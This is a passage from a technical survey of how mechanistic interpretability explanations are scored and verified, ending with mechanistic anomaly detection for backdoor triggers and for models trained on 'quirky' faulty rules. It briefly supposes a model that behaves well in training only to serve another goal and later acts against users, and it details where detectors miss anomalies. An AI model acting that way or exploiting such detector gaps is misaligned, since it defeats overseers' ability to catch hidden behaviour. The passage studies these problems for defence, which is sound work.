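If the network is almost certain of an answer, a divergence of 7 means the circuit gives that answer a probability of about 1 in 1,100. One such case is an ordinary prompt in which Stephen and Jacob are at a house and Jacob gives someone a necklace. The network continues with "Stephen" and the circuit with "Jacob".

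The worst IOI failures often had a kiss or a necklace as the object, although the published account of the circuit gives the object no role. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues later found that the object influences some of GPT-2's mistakes on the task. The dataset contains only eight objects, so objects outside it may cause worse failures.

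When the prompts in a pair could differ in every detail, the average divergence for IOI rose from 0.59 to 5.15 and the largest rose to 14.64. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend this harsher test by saying that the circuit is supposed to work regardless of the object and place. That is a fair reading of what the explanation claims, but some of the divergence comes from the replacement values. Seven of the ten worst Docstring cases used the same second prompt, which contained an argument called "file", and the circuit tended to answer "file" even though the first prompt never mentioned it. The parts outside the circuit can evidently change the answer, but this doesn't show that they normally do. The Greater-Than circuit did much better, preferring the same answer as the network even in its ten worst cases.

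These are the worst cases in a random sample, so the true worst cases may be worse. By the earlier arithmetic, we can be 95% confident that the largest of *n* independent results exceeds all but a share 3/*n* of the distribution. The largest of 59 results thus bounds the 95th percentile, and at most about three pairs in a million exceed the largest of a million results. These bounds cover only prompts built from the same templates. A million random inputs to the trigger network would include about 750 failures, so the maximum would reveal the omission. If the trigger were on for only one input in a billion, the same search would almost certainly miss it.

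### Proofs that cover every input

Covering inputs that nobody has tried requires a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The roughly 16.8 million possible inputs are few enough to check them all, and the transformers were right on 99.92% of them on average.

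Each proof consists of a program that calculates a number from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that, whatever the weights are, this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy. The simplest program runs the network on every input. Shorter programs rely on an explanation of how the network works. Here the explanation is that the network attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the next smaller one, and copies the numbers it attends to into its output.

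Wherever the explanation leaves something open, the program has to use the value that would hurt accuracy most. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. It is the opposite of optimal ablation, which fills the gaps with the least harmful constants. The table shows how the guarantee weakens as the proofs get shorter:

| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
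| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat all sufficiently small numbers alike, and bound parts of the network separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a refinement for adding up the bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ because the proofs combine worst cases differently. If two quantities depend on the same number in the input, minimizing each separately lets that number have two different values at once, which makes the result too pessimistic. The refinement moves most of the shared dependence into one of the two quantities before taking the minimums.

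The guarantee also depends on how faithful the explanation is. Some of the proofs simplify the attention step to a single pattern, and among proofs of the same type and length, the guarantee tended to be tighter for networks that fit this pattern more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a framework for judging mechanistic explanations, accordingly presents compact proofs as a way to assess them, whatever method produced them. It treats a tighter bound as a sign of accuracy and a shorter proof as a sign of simplicity. Scoring both has a clear advantage over an average error, because an explanation that becomes more accurate by keeping more of the network also becomes less simple.

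Suppose we apply pessimal ablation to the trigger example, and the right answer is *c*, the explanation's output. A proof that uses no information about the trigger must assume that the trigger is always on, so it can guarantee only 25% accuracy, although the true figure is 99.925%. A proof that uses the trigger's frequency, one input in 1,000, can guarantee 99.9%. The gap between 25% and the measured accuracy is a warning to the user that something outside the explanation could matter a great deal.

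Assuming the worst case also makes the method hard to scale. The attention step in these transformers multiplies several matrices together, and a simple approximation of their product has only a small error. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix individually and assumed the worst about how the errors combine, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. Prabhakar's limits for merged neurons grow similarly. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate in practice. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with heuristic ones for typical cases.

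A proof of this kind takes every input into account, but it still guarantees only average accuracy.

### Circuits verified over a region

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove that the outputs of a network and its circuit differ by no more than a set tolerance for every image within a small distance of some reference images. They use verification software to compare outputs, as Xiang and Shao did with compressed networks. To find the circuit, a search program starts with the entire network and removes parts one by one, restoring a part if the software can't prove that the outputs stay within the tolerance without it.

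For comparison, they ran the same search but checked each removal on sample images only, and then tested how many of the resulting circuits stayed within the tolerance over the whole region:

| Images | Sampled circuits that hold over the region | Average time, sampled | Average time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
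| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| Runway views (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

All the proved circuits hold by construction, and they were only slightly larger than the sampled ones. On the digits, for example, they had about 16 neurons instead of 13. Most of the sampled circuits therefore needed a few more parts to agree with the network on images almost identical to the ones used to find them.

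Hadad and colleagues also vary what replaces the parts outside the circuit, allowing any values that these parts can take on inputs in a region instead of using zeros or averages. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages passed this stricter test. This test addresses much of the criticism of ablation scores because the result no longer depends on one arbitrary replacement, though someone still has to choose the region.

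Requiring agreement for all inputs and all such replacements can also keep a search for a smaller circuit from getting stuck. With ordinary scores, adding a correct part to a circuit can make the score worse, and a search that removes one part at a time can stop too early. For example, a circuit might contain one part that computes the answer and two others that cancel each other out. Removing either of these two breaks the circuit, so the search keeps both, although it could safely remove them together. Hadad and colleagues prove that under certain conditions on the regions, adding parts never breaks a circuit that meets the combined requirement. The same search then always ends with a circuit from which no part or group of parts can be removed without breaking it.

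Other guarantees for circuits concern stability. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, run a search program on many random subsets of its example inputs and keep only the parts that it selects consistently. This guarantees, with high confidence, that adding, removing or exchanging a few examples would not change the certified parts. The resulting circuits were often smaller and more accurate, but the guarantee does not show that a circuit is correct, because a program that returned the same wrong circuit for every set of examples would also meet it.

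The proofs by Hadad and colleagues cover only small vision networks, because current verification software cannot handle the largest models. They also cover only images close to the reference images. The proofs would have to account for a trigger that changes a reference image only slightly, but a sticker on a traffic sign would probably change the image too much to be covered.

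## Which measures reject a wrong explanation

A measure can give a wrong explanation a perfect score. More tests, or a proof in place of tests, make the score more certain but don't fix this problem. To find out when it happens, researchers have built small counterexamples by hand and run many measures on systems that people already understand.

### Wrong explanations that pass

Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, compare four ways of judging an explanation:

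- Full causal abstraction compares every variable of the explanation with the network under every intervention.
- Interchange interventions compare only the outputs after swaps.
- Causal scrubbing compares only an average over the network's outputs, usually the average loss, before and after its replacements.
- Local consistency compares each variable straight after the step that computes it, starting from the network's own values.

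Of these, only full causal abstraction and local consistency need an explicit map for every variable.

Methods that compare only outputs can accept a mechanism that doesn't exist. Suppose a network takes two bits, *a* and *b*, has one internal part that stores *a*, and always outputs 0. Suppose the explanation also always outputs 0, but has that part storing whether *a* and *b* differ. Every swap leaves the network's and the explanation's outputs at 0, so interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. Causal scrubbing finds no change either. Requiring an explicit map rejects the explanation, because *a* alone doesn't determine whether *a* and *b* differ. The map has to leave the inputs unchanged, since the invented mechanism would be consistent if every input could be translated as 0, 0. Output-only methods can also fail when the output varies, if the invented mechanism has no effect on it. Jenner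 and colleagues suggest that a preference for simpler explanations might exclude such mechanisms, but don't know whether it would exclude all of them.

Local consistency has the opposite weakness, since it can accept an explanation that leaves out a real mechanism. Suppose a network doubles a number in two identical parts and outputs the average of the two results, but the explanation mentions only one part and equates the output with that part's value. A local check that takes all its values from a single input detects no error, because the two parts agree on any single input. Swapping in a value from a different input exposes the omitted part. On the input 3, both parts hold 6 and the output is 6. If the mentioned part's value is replaced with 10, its value on the input 5, the explanation predicts an output of 10, but the network outputs (10 + 6) / 2 = 8. Causal scrubbing also exposes the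 omitted part if researchers compare losses. It gives that part a value from a random input, which causes errors that cancel in the average output but raise the average loss, because the network was always right before.

The local check can also accept the claim that a part is constant when the part merely has the same value on every test input. The other methods sometimes reject this claim, because swaps can create combinations of values that no single input produces, and these may change the supposedly constant part's value.

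An explanation in which everything counts as relevant always passes causal scrubbing, because the method then has nothing to replace. For example, an explanation could have a variable for every part of the network, with each variable storing only the values of its predecessors. This explanation carries the input along without ever computing an answer. The other methods reject it because its output isn't the network's output. A commenter who uses causal scrubbing replied that this limitation isn't fundamental to the method, and that nobody had yet written up a version that also changes values in the explanation.

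The last counterexample passes if researchers swap only one variable at a time, as early papers on interchange interventions did. The network has five parts that all check whether a number lies between 5 and 10, and it outputs the majority result. The explanation gives these parts different jobs:

| Parts | What the network computes | What the explanation claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Between 5 and 10 | At least 5 |
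| 3 and 4 | Between 5 and 10 | At most 10 |
| 5 | Between 5 and 10 | Between 5 and 10 |
| Output | True if at least three parts are true | True if at least four parts are true |

Swapping a single part never changes the output of the network or the explanation. In the network, one changed part cannot override the other four. In the explanation, a number in the range makes all five parts true, and changing one still leaves four true. A number outside the range makes two parts true, and changing one makes at most three true.

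Swapping two parts at once reveals the difference. If the base input is 7 and parts 1 and 2 are given their values on the input 1, both models have three true parts, but the network outputs "true" and the explanation outputs "false". Causal scrubbing also detects the error. If the possible inputs are 1, 7 and 18, all equally likely, the network outputs "true" a third of the time, but the scrubbed network does so only 11 times in 48, or about 23%.

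| Wrong explanation | Full causal abstraction | Interchange interventions | Causal scrubbing | Local consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invents a mechanism that never reaches the output | Rejects | Accept | Accepts | Rejects |
| Mentions one of two copies | Rejects | Reject | Rejects if it compares losses | Often accepts |
| Declares everything relevant | Rejects | Reject | Accepts | Rejects |
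| Gives five equal parts different jobs | Rejects | Accept with single swaps, reject with several | Rejects | Rejects |

The methods also differ when they measure the size of an error. Errors can cancel in causal scrubbing's average. In the double pendulum, a tiny local error goes with a completely wrong final output.

### Whether to use the strictest test

Any explanation that passes full causal abstraction also passes interchange interventions and local consistency. Jenner and colleagues think that passing one of the other methods never guarantees passing another, although they haven't written down a counterexample for every pair. An explanation that passes full causal abstraction may still fail causal scrubbing, because causal scrubbing gives every path through the network its own copy of the input. Suppose part A feeds B and C, B also feeds C, and both B and C feed the output. Swapping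 values between runs on different inputs can mix at most two inputs in that output, since fixing B and C cuts off A, while causal scrubbing can mix three, one for each path from A to the output.

In a discussion that gives only his own views, Jenner doubts that an explanation should always have to pass every test. Stricter tests make acceptable explanations harder to find and may force them to include more of the network. He hopes that strictness helps explanations remain accurate on unfamiliar inputs, but considers the evidence for this poor. Strictness could even be harmful in anomaly detection, where an explanation should fail on some unfamiliar inputs.

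Whether an explanation must include both copies of the duplicated mechanism depends on its intended use. Someone who plans to change values inside the network has to know about both, because editing one has only half the expected effect, but knowing about one is enough to predict outputs on ordinary inputs. Jenner admits to being confused about what it means for a mechanism to matter to the output if nobody intends to intervene.

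Explicit maps can also lead researchers to reject a correct explanation. A part of the network might store its input in a scrambled form that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. An explanation in which this part stores the input is right in principle, but finding the map would require reversing the scrambling.

None of the four methods tests a network's mechanism in more detail than the explanation gives. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* uses the example of an explanation that says a group of parts sorts a list. Causal scrubbing correctly accepts this explanation whichever sorting algorithm the network uses, but readers can easily assume that the test has confirmed the most obvious one. Two algorithms that agree on every test input can also behave very differently on other inputs. An explanation is therefore no more reassuring than the most harmful mechanism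 that fits it.

### The Causal Abstraction Error

Méloux and colleagues designed a measure that tests both the variables an explanation names and the parts it leaves out. Each test of the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE) involves outside influences *u*, such as the input, an intervention *μ* on the network, and a matching intervention *ν* on the explanation. The error on one test is

*e*(*u*, *μ*, *ν*) = *D*( explanation under *ν*, *A*(network under *u* and *μ*) )

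where *D* and *A* are again the distance and the abstraction map. The explanation also receives a translated version of *u* if it has random influences of its own. The CAE is the average of *e* over many tests, which researchers can draw in either of two directions:

- Top-down sampling draws *ν* first. It chooses how many variables of the explanation to set, then which ones, then their values, each time with equal probabilities. It then picks a random network state that the map translates into those values.
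- Bottom-up sampling draws *μ* directly from the possible states of the network and uses the map to calculate *ν*.

If an explanation is exact, both directions give a score of 0. Otherwise the scores can differ, because the two directions test different situations. In the three-gate circuit from the beginning, gate B₁ has the value 1 when two units of the network are exactly equal. Top-down sampling sets B₁ to 1 in half of the tests that target it. Bottom-up sampling draws two numbers at random, so it would almost never draw an equal pair and test that value. In the benchmark described below, top-down sampling was also better at exposing a reversed rule in a model of gene regulation.

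The CAE tests the unmapped parts by treating them as one extra target that an intervention can select. When an intervention selects this target, the program replaces each true-or-false value in the unmapped parts with a random one and each continuous number with Gaussian noise, and it changes nothing in the explanation. If the unmapped parts are irrelevant, as the explanation implies, the outputs still match. Any effect they have raises the error.

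The researcher chooses how often to disturb the unmapped parts, and this choice matters a lot for the network with the rare trigger. The trigger is the unmapped part, and a disturbed trigger is on half the time. If *a* and *b* take their ordinary values, the explanation fails on 37.5% of the tests that disturb the trigger, as with the coin flip earlier.

| Share of tests that disturb the trigger | Average error |
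|---|---|
| None | 0.00075 |
| 20% | 0.076 |
| 50% | 0.188 |

Even the middle value is about 100 times the error without tests that disturb unmapped parts, but a researcher who accepts errors of up to 0.10 would still accept this explanation. Reporting the error on those tests separately would be more informative. Here it would be 0.375, however many of them there were.

### Ten systems with known explanations

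Méloux and colleagues compared the CAE with more than thirty other measures on ten simulated systems, each with an explanation that specialists accept. For example, the ideal gas law explains a simulated gas of 128 particles, and the Lotka-Volterra equations explain how the numbers of predators and prey change in a simulation of individual animals. Other systems include an adder made of logic gates and the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers. Only one is a neural network, a small version of the compiled transformer that ranks numbers.

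The researchers also made wrong versions of each pair. In one, the explanation of the adder uses OR where the circuit uses XOR. In another, prey reproduce 1.5 times as fast in the equations as in the simulation. Sometimes they changed the system instead, for example by fixing one bit of the processor's main register at 0. After rescaling all scores to between 0 and 1, they required a measure to give at most 0.10 to a right explanation and at least 0.15 to a wrong one.

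Measures that compare only ordinary outputs missed many wrong explanations. Several measures from information theory gave high errors to correct explanations because they were sensitive to details of the data unrelated to causes. Measures based on causal abstraction separated right from wrong explanations best, and they applied to every system. But some of the other measures were at a disadvantage. Sobol indices, for example, which divide the variation in an output among the inputs, often had too few samples, and Méloux and colleagues warn against concluding that the indices are uninformative.

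The gas example gives the best evidence that the size of the CAE is meaningful. In a thin gas, the ideal gas law predicts pressure from volume and temperature with an error of 0.023. The error rises steadily towards 1 as the gas gets denser. The Van der Waals equation accounts for the size of the particles and their attraction, and its error stays below 0.05 up to higher densities before it fails too. Méloux and colleagues also changed the power of temperature in the ideal gas law. The error was close to 0 for the correct power of 1, about 0.7 for 0.5 and about 0.42 for 1.5.

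Small differences are less reliable. Méloux and colleagues describe the Van der Waals equation as marginally more faithful in most conditions in the thin gas, but their figures show this for only one of the three quantities it can predict:

| Predicted quantity | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals equation |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 0.023 | 0.014 |
| Volume | 0.040 | 0.052 |
| Temperature | 0.028 | 0.044 |

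Each figure comes from only ten samples, so the differences may be due to chance.

### Six planted errors

A further experiment used six small models with errors that ordinary observation could not reveal. For each, the researchers calculated every measure 100 times on a right and a wrong pairing of system and explanation, then tested whether the two sets of scores differed significantly. The table compares interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the CAE without tests of unmapped parts, and the full CAE:

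| Planted error | IIA | CAE without unmapped parts | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A left-out food resource changes the number of prey | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Two left-out bits can switch the output on | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| An intermediate value is wrong, but a later step compensates | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| A variable without influence appears as a cause of the output | Caught | Caught | Caught |
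| A rule is wrong only for a value that no input produces | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| A real cause of the output appears to have no influence | Missed | Caught | Caught |

No measure outside causal abstraction consistently caught the errors. This is unsurprising, since the researchers chose errors that show up only under intervention.

The two omitted bits, *a* and *b*, resemble the rare trigger. The system outputs *m* OR (*a* XOR *b*), while the explanation outputs only *m*. The extra path activates only when *a* and *b* are disturbed independently, so a test that doesn't disturb them can't find it. For this kind of error, the case for testing unmapped parts follows from logic rather than from the statistics.

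The compensating error is weaker evidence against interchange interventions than it appears from the table. The system calculates *m* = 2*x* and then *z* = *m* + 3. The explanation calculates *m* = 3*x* and then *z* = (2/3)*m* + 3. If the source input is 3, an interchange intervention sets *m* to the value each model calculates for itself, 6 in the system and 9 in the explanation, and both output 9. The CAE uses a map that leaves *m* unchanged, so it sets *m* to 6 in both models. The system then outputs 9 and the explanation outputs 7.

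The same explanation would be exact, however, with a map that multiplies *m* by 1.5. The mistake is therefore in the claim about how the system stores the variable, not in the steps or their order. Interchange interventions involve no such claim, which is one reason people use them on networks whose internal codes nobody knows.

Two other results for interchange interventions are hard to reconcile with the usual definition. One is for the explanation that gives a real cause no influence. The system calculates *m* = 2*x* + 1 and then *y* = 1.5*m* + 0.5, while the explanation calculates *y* = 3*x* + 2 directly from the input. If the base input is 0 and the source input is 1, the swap sets *m* to 3, so the system outputs 5 and the explanation outputs 2. Swaps should therefore catch this error, but the table lists it as missed.

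Conversely, swaps should miss the rule that is wrong only for a value that no input produces. In that model, ordinary inputs give the variable only the values 0 and 2, and the two versions of the rule differ only at 1. A swap copies values from ordinary runs, so it never produces a 1. Méloux and colleagues nevertheless report that interchange interventions caught this error, and they give no reason for either result. On the usual definition, the total would still be two out of six, but a different two.

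Testing unmapped parts also raised the error of the right explanation in the model with the unreachable value, because noise in those parts sometimes pushed the system into states that no input produces. The full CAE therefore needed more tests to tell right explanations from wrong ones than the version that left unmapped parts alone.

### How much the benchmark proves

The same researchers designed the CAE, built the benchmark, planted the errors, and set the thresholds of 0.10 and 0.15 after seeing how the measures scored. A measure designed to catch certain kinds of error will naturally do well on examples of them. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of systems and errors is open to debate, and propose adding systems from other researchers and perhaps blind evaluations. Because a single counterexample is enough to show that a measure misses a particular error, the results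 so far are good evidence of such failures, but much weaker evidence that the CAE would catch errors its designers didn't think of.

Detecting the planted errors is also easier than the task a user faces. With 100 scores for a right explanation and 100 for a wrong one, even a small difference can be statistically significant, but a user has one explanation and no correct version to compare it with.

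Most of the ten systems have no unmapped parts to test. An appendix lists the adder and the model of gene regulation as the only exceptions, but according to its description, the adder has no unmapped parts either. The evidence for tests of unmapped parts therefore comes mainly from two of the six small models. In several systems, the researchers declared components such as internal wires to be "internal" rather than unmapped, which exempts them from being disturbed. That is harmless when everyone agrees on how a circuit works, but in a trained network the same exemption could hide the part that the explanation has overlooked.

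The test may be hard to apply to large networks for another reason. An explanation of a language model typically leaves out most of the model. Replacing all the omitted parts with noise at once would probably destroy the behaviour being explained, much as zero ablation does, so even a useful explanation would fail. Milder noise might never activate a trigger. Applying the test to a language model therefore requires the same choice of replacement values that makes circuit scores so variable.

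All the explanations in the benchmark are also deterministic. As Jenner expected in an early agenda, an approximate explanation often has to give probabilities. The CAE can compare distributions, but the benchmark doesn't show how well this works. Comparing individual runs would require matching the chance events in the network with those in the explanation, which Méloux and colleagues leave to future work.

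The most serious limitation is that the CAE judges an explanation together with a supplied map. Méloux and colleagues made their maps by hand and concede that a sufficiently contrived map can pass. They mention three partial safeguards: each part of the network may belong to only one variable, tests disturb the unmapped parts, and interventions set several variables at once. If "part" means a single unit, the first safeguard would also exclude learned rotations that spread a variable over many units. But researchers regain the freedom to contrive a map if they may transform the network's state before dividing it into parts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* concludes that without an assumption about how networks store information, researchers have no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy.

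*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) avoids the problem by not learning a map. It simplifies a network by replacing some of its mechanisms and keeping a selection of its internal values. The map reads off the values that remain, and an intervention on one of them is the same in the network and the simplified version, so a high score can't come from a cleverly chosen map. But the explanation's variables are the network's own internal values, which a person may not be able to interpret.

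## What anomaly detection needs from an explanation

Mechanistic anomaly detection uses leaks as a warning, whereas every measure so far counts them against the explanation. If an explanation accounts for a network's behaviour on inputs that people trust, the network may be working differently on an input where the explanation fails.

### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano set out the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI alignment. "ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. In Christiano's example, cameras film a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. The cameras will show a diamond if it stays in place, but also if a thief swaps it for a fake or tampers with them, so the model's prediction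 alone can't distinguish these cases.

Christiano proposes three steps:

1. Collect trusted inputs, on which the diamond appears safe only because it is safe.
2. Find an explanation of why the model predicts a diamond on these inputs. For example, the model might simulate a stable arrangement of atoms that reflects light in the same way from one frame to the next.
3. For each new input on which the model predicts a diamond, check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction.

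If a thief swaps in a fake between two frames, the predicted image doesn't change, but the arrangement of atoms does. The usual explanation no longer applies, so the detector flags the input.

Christiano takes a number *f*(*x*) that describes the model's output on an input *x*. For a new input *x\**, he asks how much of the deviation from the average, *f*(*x\**) − E[*f*], has the same causes as the variation in *f* on trusted inputs. An input is suspicious if the model processes it in an unusual way, whether or not the input itself looks unusual. Ordinary anomaly detection, by contrast, looks for inputs that are unusual in themselves.

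Christiano hoped that the method would also catch a model that behaves well in training only because doing so serves some other goal, and later acts against its users. He left open what should count as an explanation. ARC was working on heuristic arguments, which estimate the result of a computation without proving it, and he named causal scrubbing as another candidate.

### An error for each input

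The proposal requires a separate error for every input. Let *ℓ*(*x*) be the leak on input *x*, meaning the distance between what the explanation predicts and what the network does. The detector flags *x* if *ℓ*(*x*) is above a threshold *τ*. It works if

- *ℓ*(*x*) is at most *τ* on nearly all ordinary inputs,
- *ℓ*(*x*) is above *τ* on anomalous inputs.

An average says little about either condition. If a share *q* of inputs is anomalous, then

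average error = (1 − *q*) × average leak on ordinary inputs + *q* × average leak on anomalous inputs

With *q* = 0.001 and leaks between 0 and 1, the last term is at most 0.001. A detector that catches every anomaly can therefore have a slightly higher average error than one that catches none.

The network with the rare trigger is an extreme case. It outputs *c* OR *t*, where *t* is the trigger:

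| Explanation | Average error | Share of triggered inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| *c* | 0.00075 | 75% |
| *c* OR *t* | 0 | 0% |

The second explanation is the true one, so someone who wants to understand the network should prefer it. But it is useless as a detector, because it predicts the anomaly correctly and so never leaks.

An explanation for anomaly detection should therefore cover what the network does on trusted inputs and nothing more. Fitting it to trusted inputs doesn't guarantee this. If the trigger *t* is off in all of them, *c* and *c* OR *t* fit equally well, and the only reason to choose *c* is a preference for simpler explanations. Jenner's demand that an explanation be as small as possible therefore also serves to keep it from covering behaviour that nobody has approved.

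### What a comparison of outputs misses

The explanation *c* flags only 75% of triggered inputs because *c* is 1 on the other 25%. The network would then output 1 with or without the trigger, so the outputs agree. An intervention on the same input can still expose the trigger. The last two columns show what happens if someone forces *c* to 0:

| *t* | *c* | Network | Explanation | Network, *c* forced to 0 | Explanation, *c* forced to 0 |
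|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With the trigger on, the network's output no longer depends on *c*, and the intervention reveals this in both of the last two rows.

The missed 25% matter to a user who regards the trigger as a sign of an attack, but not to one who only wants to block wrong outputs, because the trigger doesn't change the output on these inputs. In the vault example, comparing outputs misses every anomaly, because the cameras show a diamond whether or not one is there.

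Internal tests also give an imperfect explanation more chances to fail on harmless inputs. If ten interventions each expose a leak on 1% of ordinary inputs, together they could flag up to 10% of those inputs.

Comparing outputs has a further weakness if they must match exactly. The explanation would then produce every output that passes, so a user could run it instead of the network. Keeping the network makes sense if the comparison allows some difference and the network's outputs are better than the explanation's, or if the explanation covers only part of the computation.

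### How a false-alarm budget sets the tolerable leak

Suppose the explanation *c* also fails on 1% of ordinary inputs for reasons unrelated to the trigger. Out of a million inputs, 1,000 have the trigger on, and comparing outputs flags 750 of these. It also flags 1% of the other 999,000, which is 9,990. Only about 7% of the 10,740 flagged inputs have the trigger on, although the explanation is right on 99% of ordinary inputs.

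| Ordinary inputs on which the explanation fails | False alarms per million inputs | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 43% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 88% |

In general, if the detector catches a share *h* of anomalies and flags a share *e* of ordinary inputs,

share of flags that are real = *qh* / ( *qh* + (1 − *q*)*e* )

Users can rarely work backwards from this formula, because they don't know how common anomalies are. They do know how many false alarms they can investigate. A team that can investigate 1,000 per million inputs needs an explanation that causes false alarms on at most 0.1% of ordinary inputs. By the earlier rule for rare errors, confirming this rate takes about 3,000 ordinary inputs without a false alarm.

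If leaks vary in size, the budget determines the threshold. With a budget of 1%, the threshold has to be at the 99th percentile of leaks on ordinary inputs, and the detector misses any anomaly with a smaller leak. In the tests by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, that percentile was a KL divergence of 0.33 for the Greater-Than circuit and 2.49 for the IOI circuit. If the network is almost certain of an answer, a detector with the Greater-Than threshold raises an alarm when the circuit gives that answer a probability below about 72%. With the IOI threshold, the probability has to fall below about 8%, so the detector would miss much larger anomalies.

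The acceptable leak therefore depends on how many false alarms a user can tolerate and the size of the anomalies the user needs to catch. An explanation is good enough if its leaks on nearly all ordinary inputs are smaller than the leaks those anomalies cause. The average leak can be higher as long as the two ranges don't overlap.

### When the trusted inputs contain anomalies

A few of the trusted inputs may involve tampering. The best explanation will then include tampering among the reasons why the diamond appears safe, so later tampering will cause no leak. To fix this, Christiano proposes choosing a small number *ε*, larger than the share of the behaviour that bad reasons could account for. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − *ε* of the behaviour might then be the complete set of good ones. A new input passes only if every such set accounts for it.

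In the trigger example, suppose the trusted inputs include the trigger at its usual rate and the explanation is *c* OR *t*. The network outputs 1 on 25.075% of inputs, 25% because of *c* and 0.075% because of the trigger alone. So *c* accounts for 99.7% of these outputs, and with *ε* = 1% it could be the only good reason. The detector then flags an input with the trigger on and *c* = 0, although the full explanation predicts its output correctly. Inputs with *c* = 1 pass, because no set without *c* accounts for enough of the behaviour.

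A complete explanation can therefore still be useful, as long as it separates into distinct reasons. Christiano stresses that the method must leave out whole reasons rather than hand-picked cases. Otherwise it could always leave out just the input being tested, and every input would look suspicious.

The method also flags harmless reasons that are rare enough to leave out. Christiano imagines that a billion equally common mechanisms make the diamond appear stable and that *ε* is one in a billion. An explanation that omits any one of them still explains enough, so the detector can't distinguish a single harmless mechanism from tampering. He considers such false alarms mild and manageable, since a smaller *ε* would remove them. But *ε* can't be smaller than the share of bad reasons among the trusted inputs, so how small it can be depends on how carefully someone has checked those inputs.

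### Detectors for quirky language models

Experiments so far have mostly used detectors that don't rely on an explanation. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when the prompt contained an "Alice-like" name and to use a faulty rule when it contained a "Bob-like" name. The tasks included arithmetic, the populations of cities and the sentiment of a text.

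The trusted inputs were easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test inputs were hard questions with other names of both kinds, so even the normal ones differed from what the detectors had seen. A detector had to give the Bob-like inputs higher scores. Johnston and colleagues report the AUROC, the probability that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows averages over tasks for detectors that judge one input at a time:

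| What the detector examines | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activations | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Estimated effect of each attention head on the answer | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Estimated effect of changes inside the model on a probe that predicts its answer | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Number of active autoencoder features never seen on trusted inputs | Not reported | 0.737 |

The first three detectors score how isolated an input is from the trusted ones. The second and third come closest to being mechanistic, because they estimate what influences the answer. These two did about as well as plain activations on Mistral and slightly worse on Llama. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, from EleutherAI, the research group behind the study, also reports that none of its mechanistic methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations.

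The averages hide large differences between tasks. On Llama, the mean over all detectors was 0.932 for addition but 0.528 for sentiment, although the model had learned to treat the two kinds of name differently in both tasks. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked across all models and tasks, and concluded that the technique may suit low-stakes uses but needs to improve before anyone relies on it for high-stakes ones.

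An AUROC of 0.85 is also worse than it sounds when anomalies are rare. If the scores of normal and anomalous inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with this AUROC catches only about 5% of anomalies at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 would catch only about 58%.

More encouragingly, the activation detector for Mistral scored 0.841 on questions where the correct answer and the faulty rule's answer match, compared with 0.807 where they differ. Internal signals can therefore reveal anomalies that comparing outputs misses. But the detectors may have recognised how the model represents a Bob-like name rather than its use of the faulty rule. Johnston and colleagues had suspected this of an earlier version with only two names, and detection became harder in most tasks when they added more names.

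EleutherAI also found that detectors worked better when they scored whole batches of inputs together. Johnston and colleagues' best batch method had an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral. Batching helps because anomalous inputs resemble one another and were common in these tests. Batching doesn't help someone who needs to catch an anomaly the first time it occurs.

### Functional attribution

A newer method compares inputs by the weights they depend on. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, start from the idea that two inputs share a mechanism if small changes to the weights affect both in the same way. For example, a network may recognise most aeroplanes by their wings but also answer "aeroplane" whenever it sees a checkerboard pattern that an attacker has trained it to respond to. Changing the weights that detect wings affects all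 the normal pictures together and has little effect on the checkerboard one. The method works as follows:

1. Change the network's weights slightly and at random many times, staying close to their trained values.
2. After each change, record the loss on every trusted input and every new one, using the network's original answer as the right answer.
3. Calculate how strongly the losses on each new input correlate with those on the trusted inputs, and flag the input if the correlation is low.

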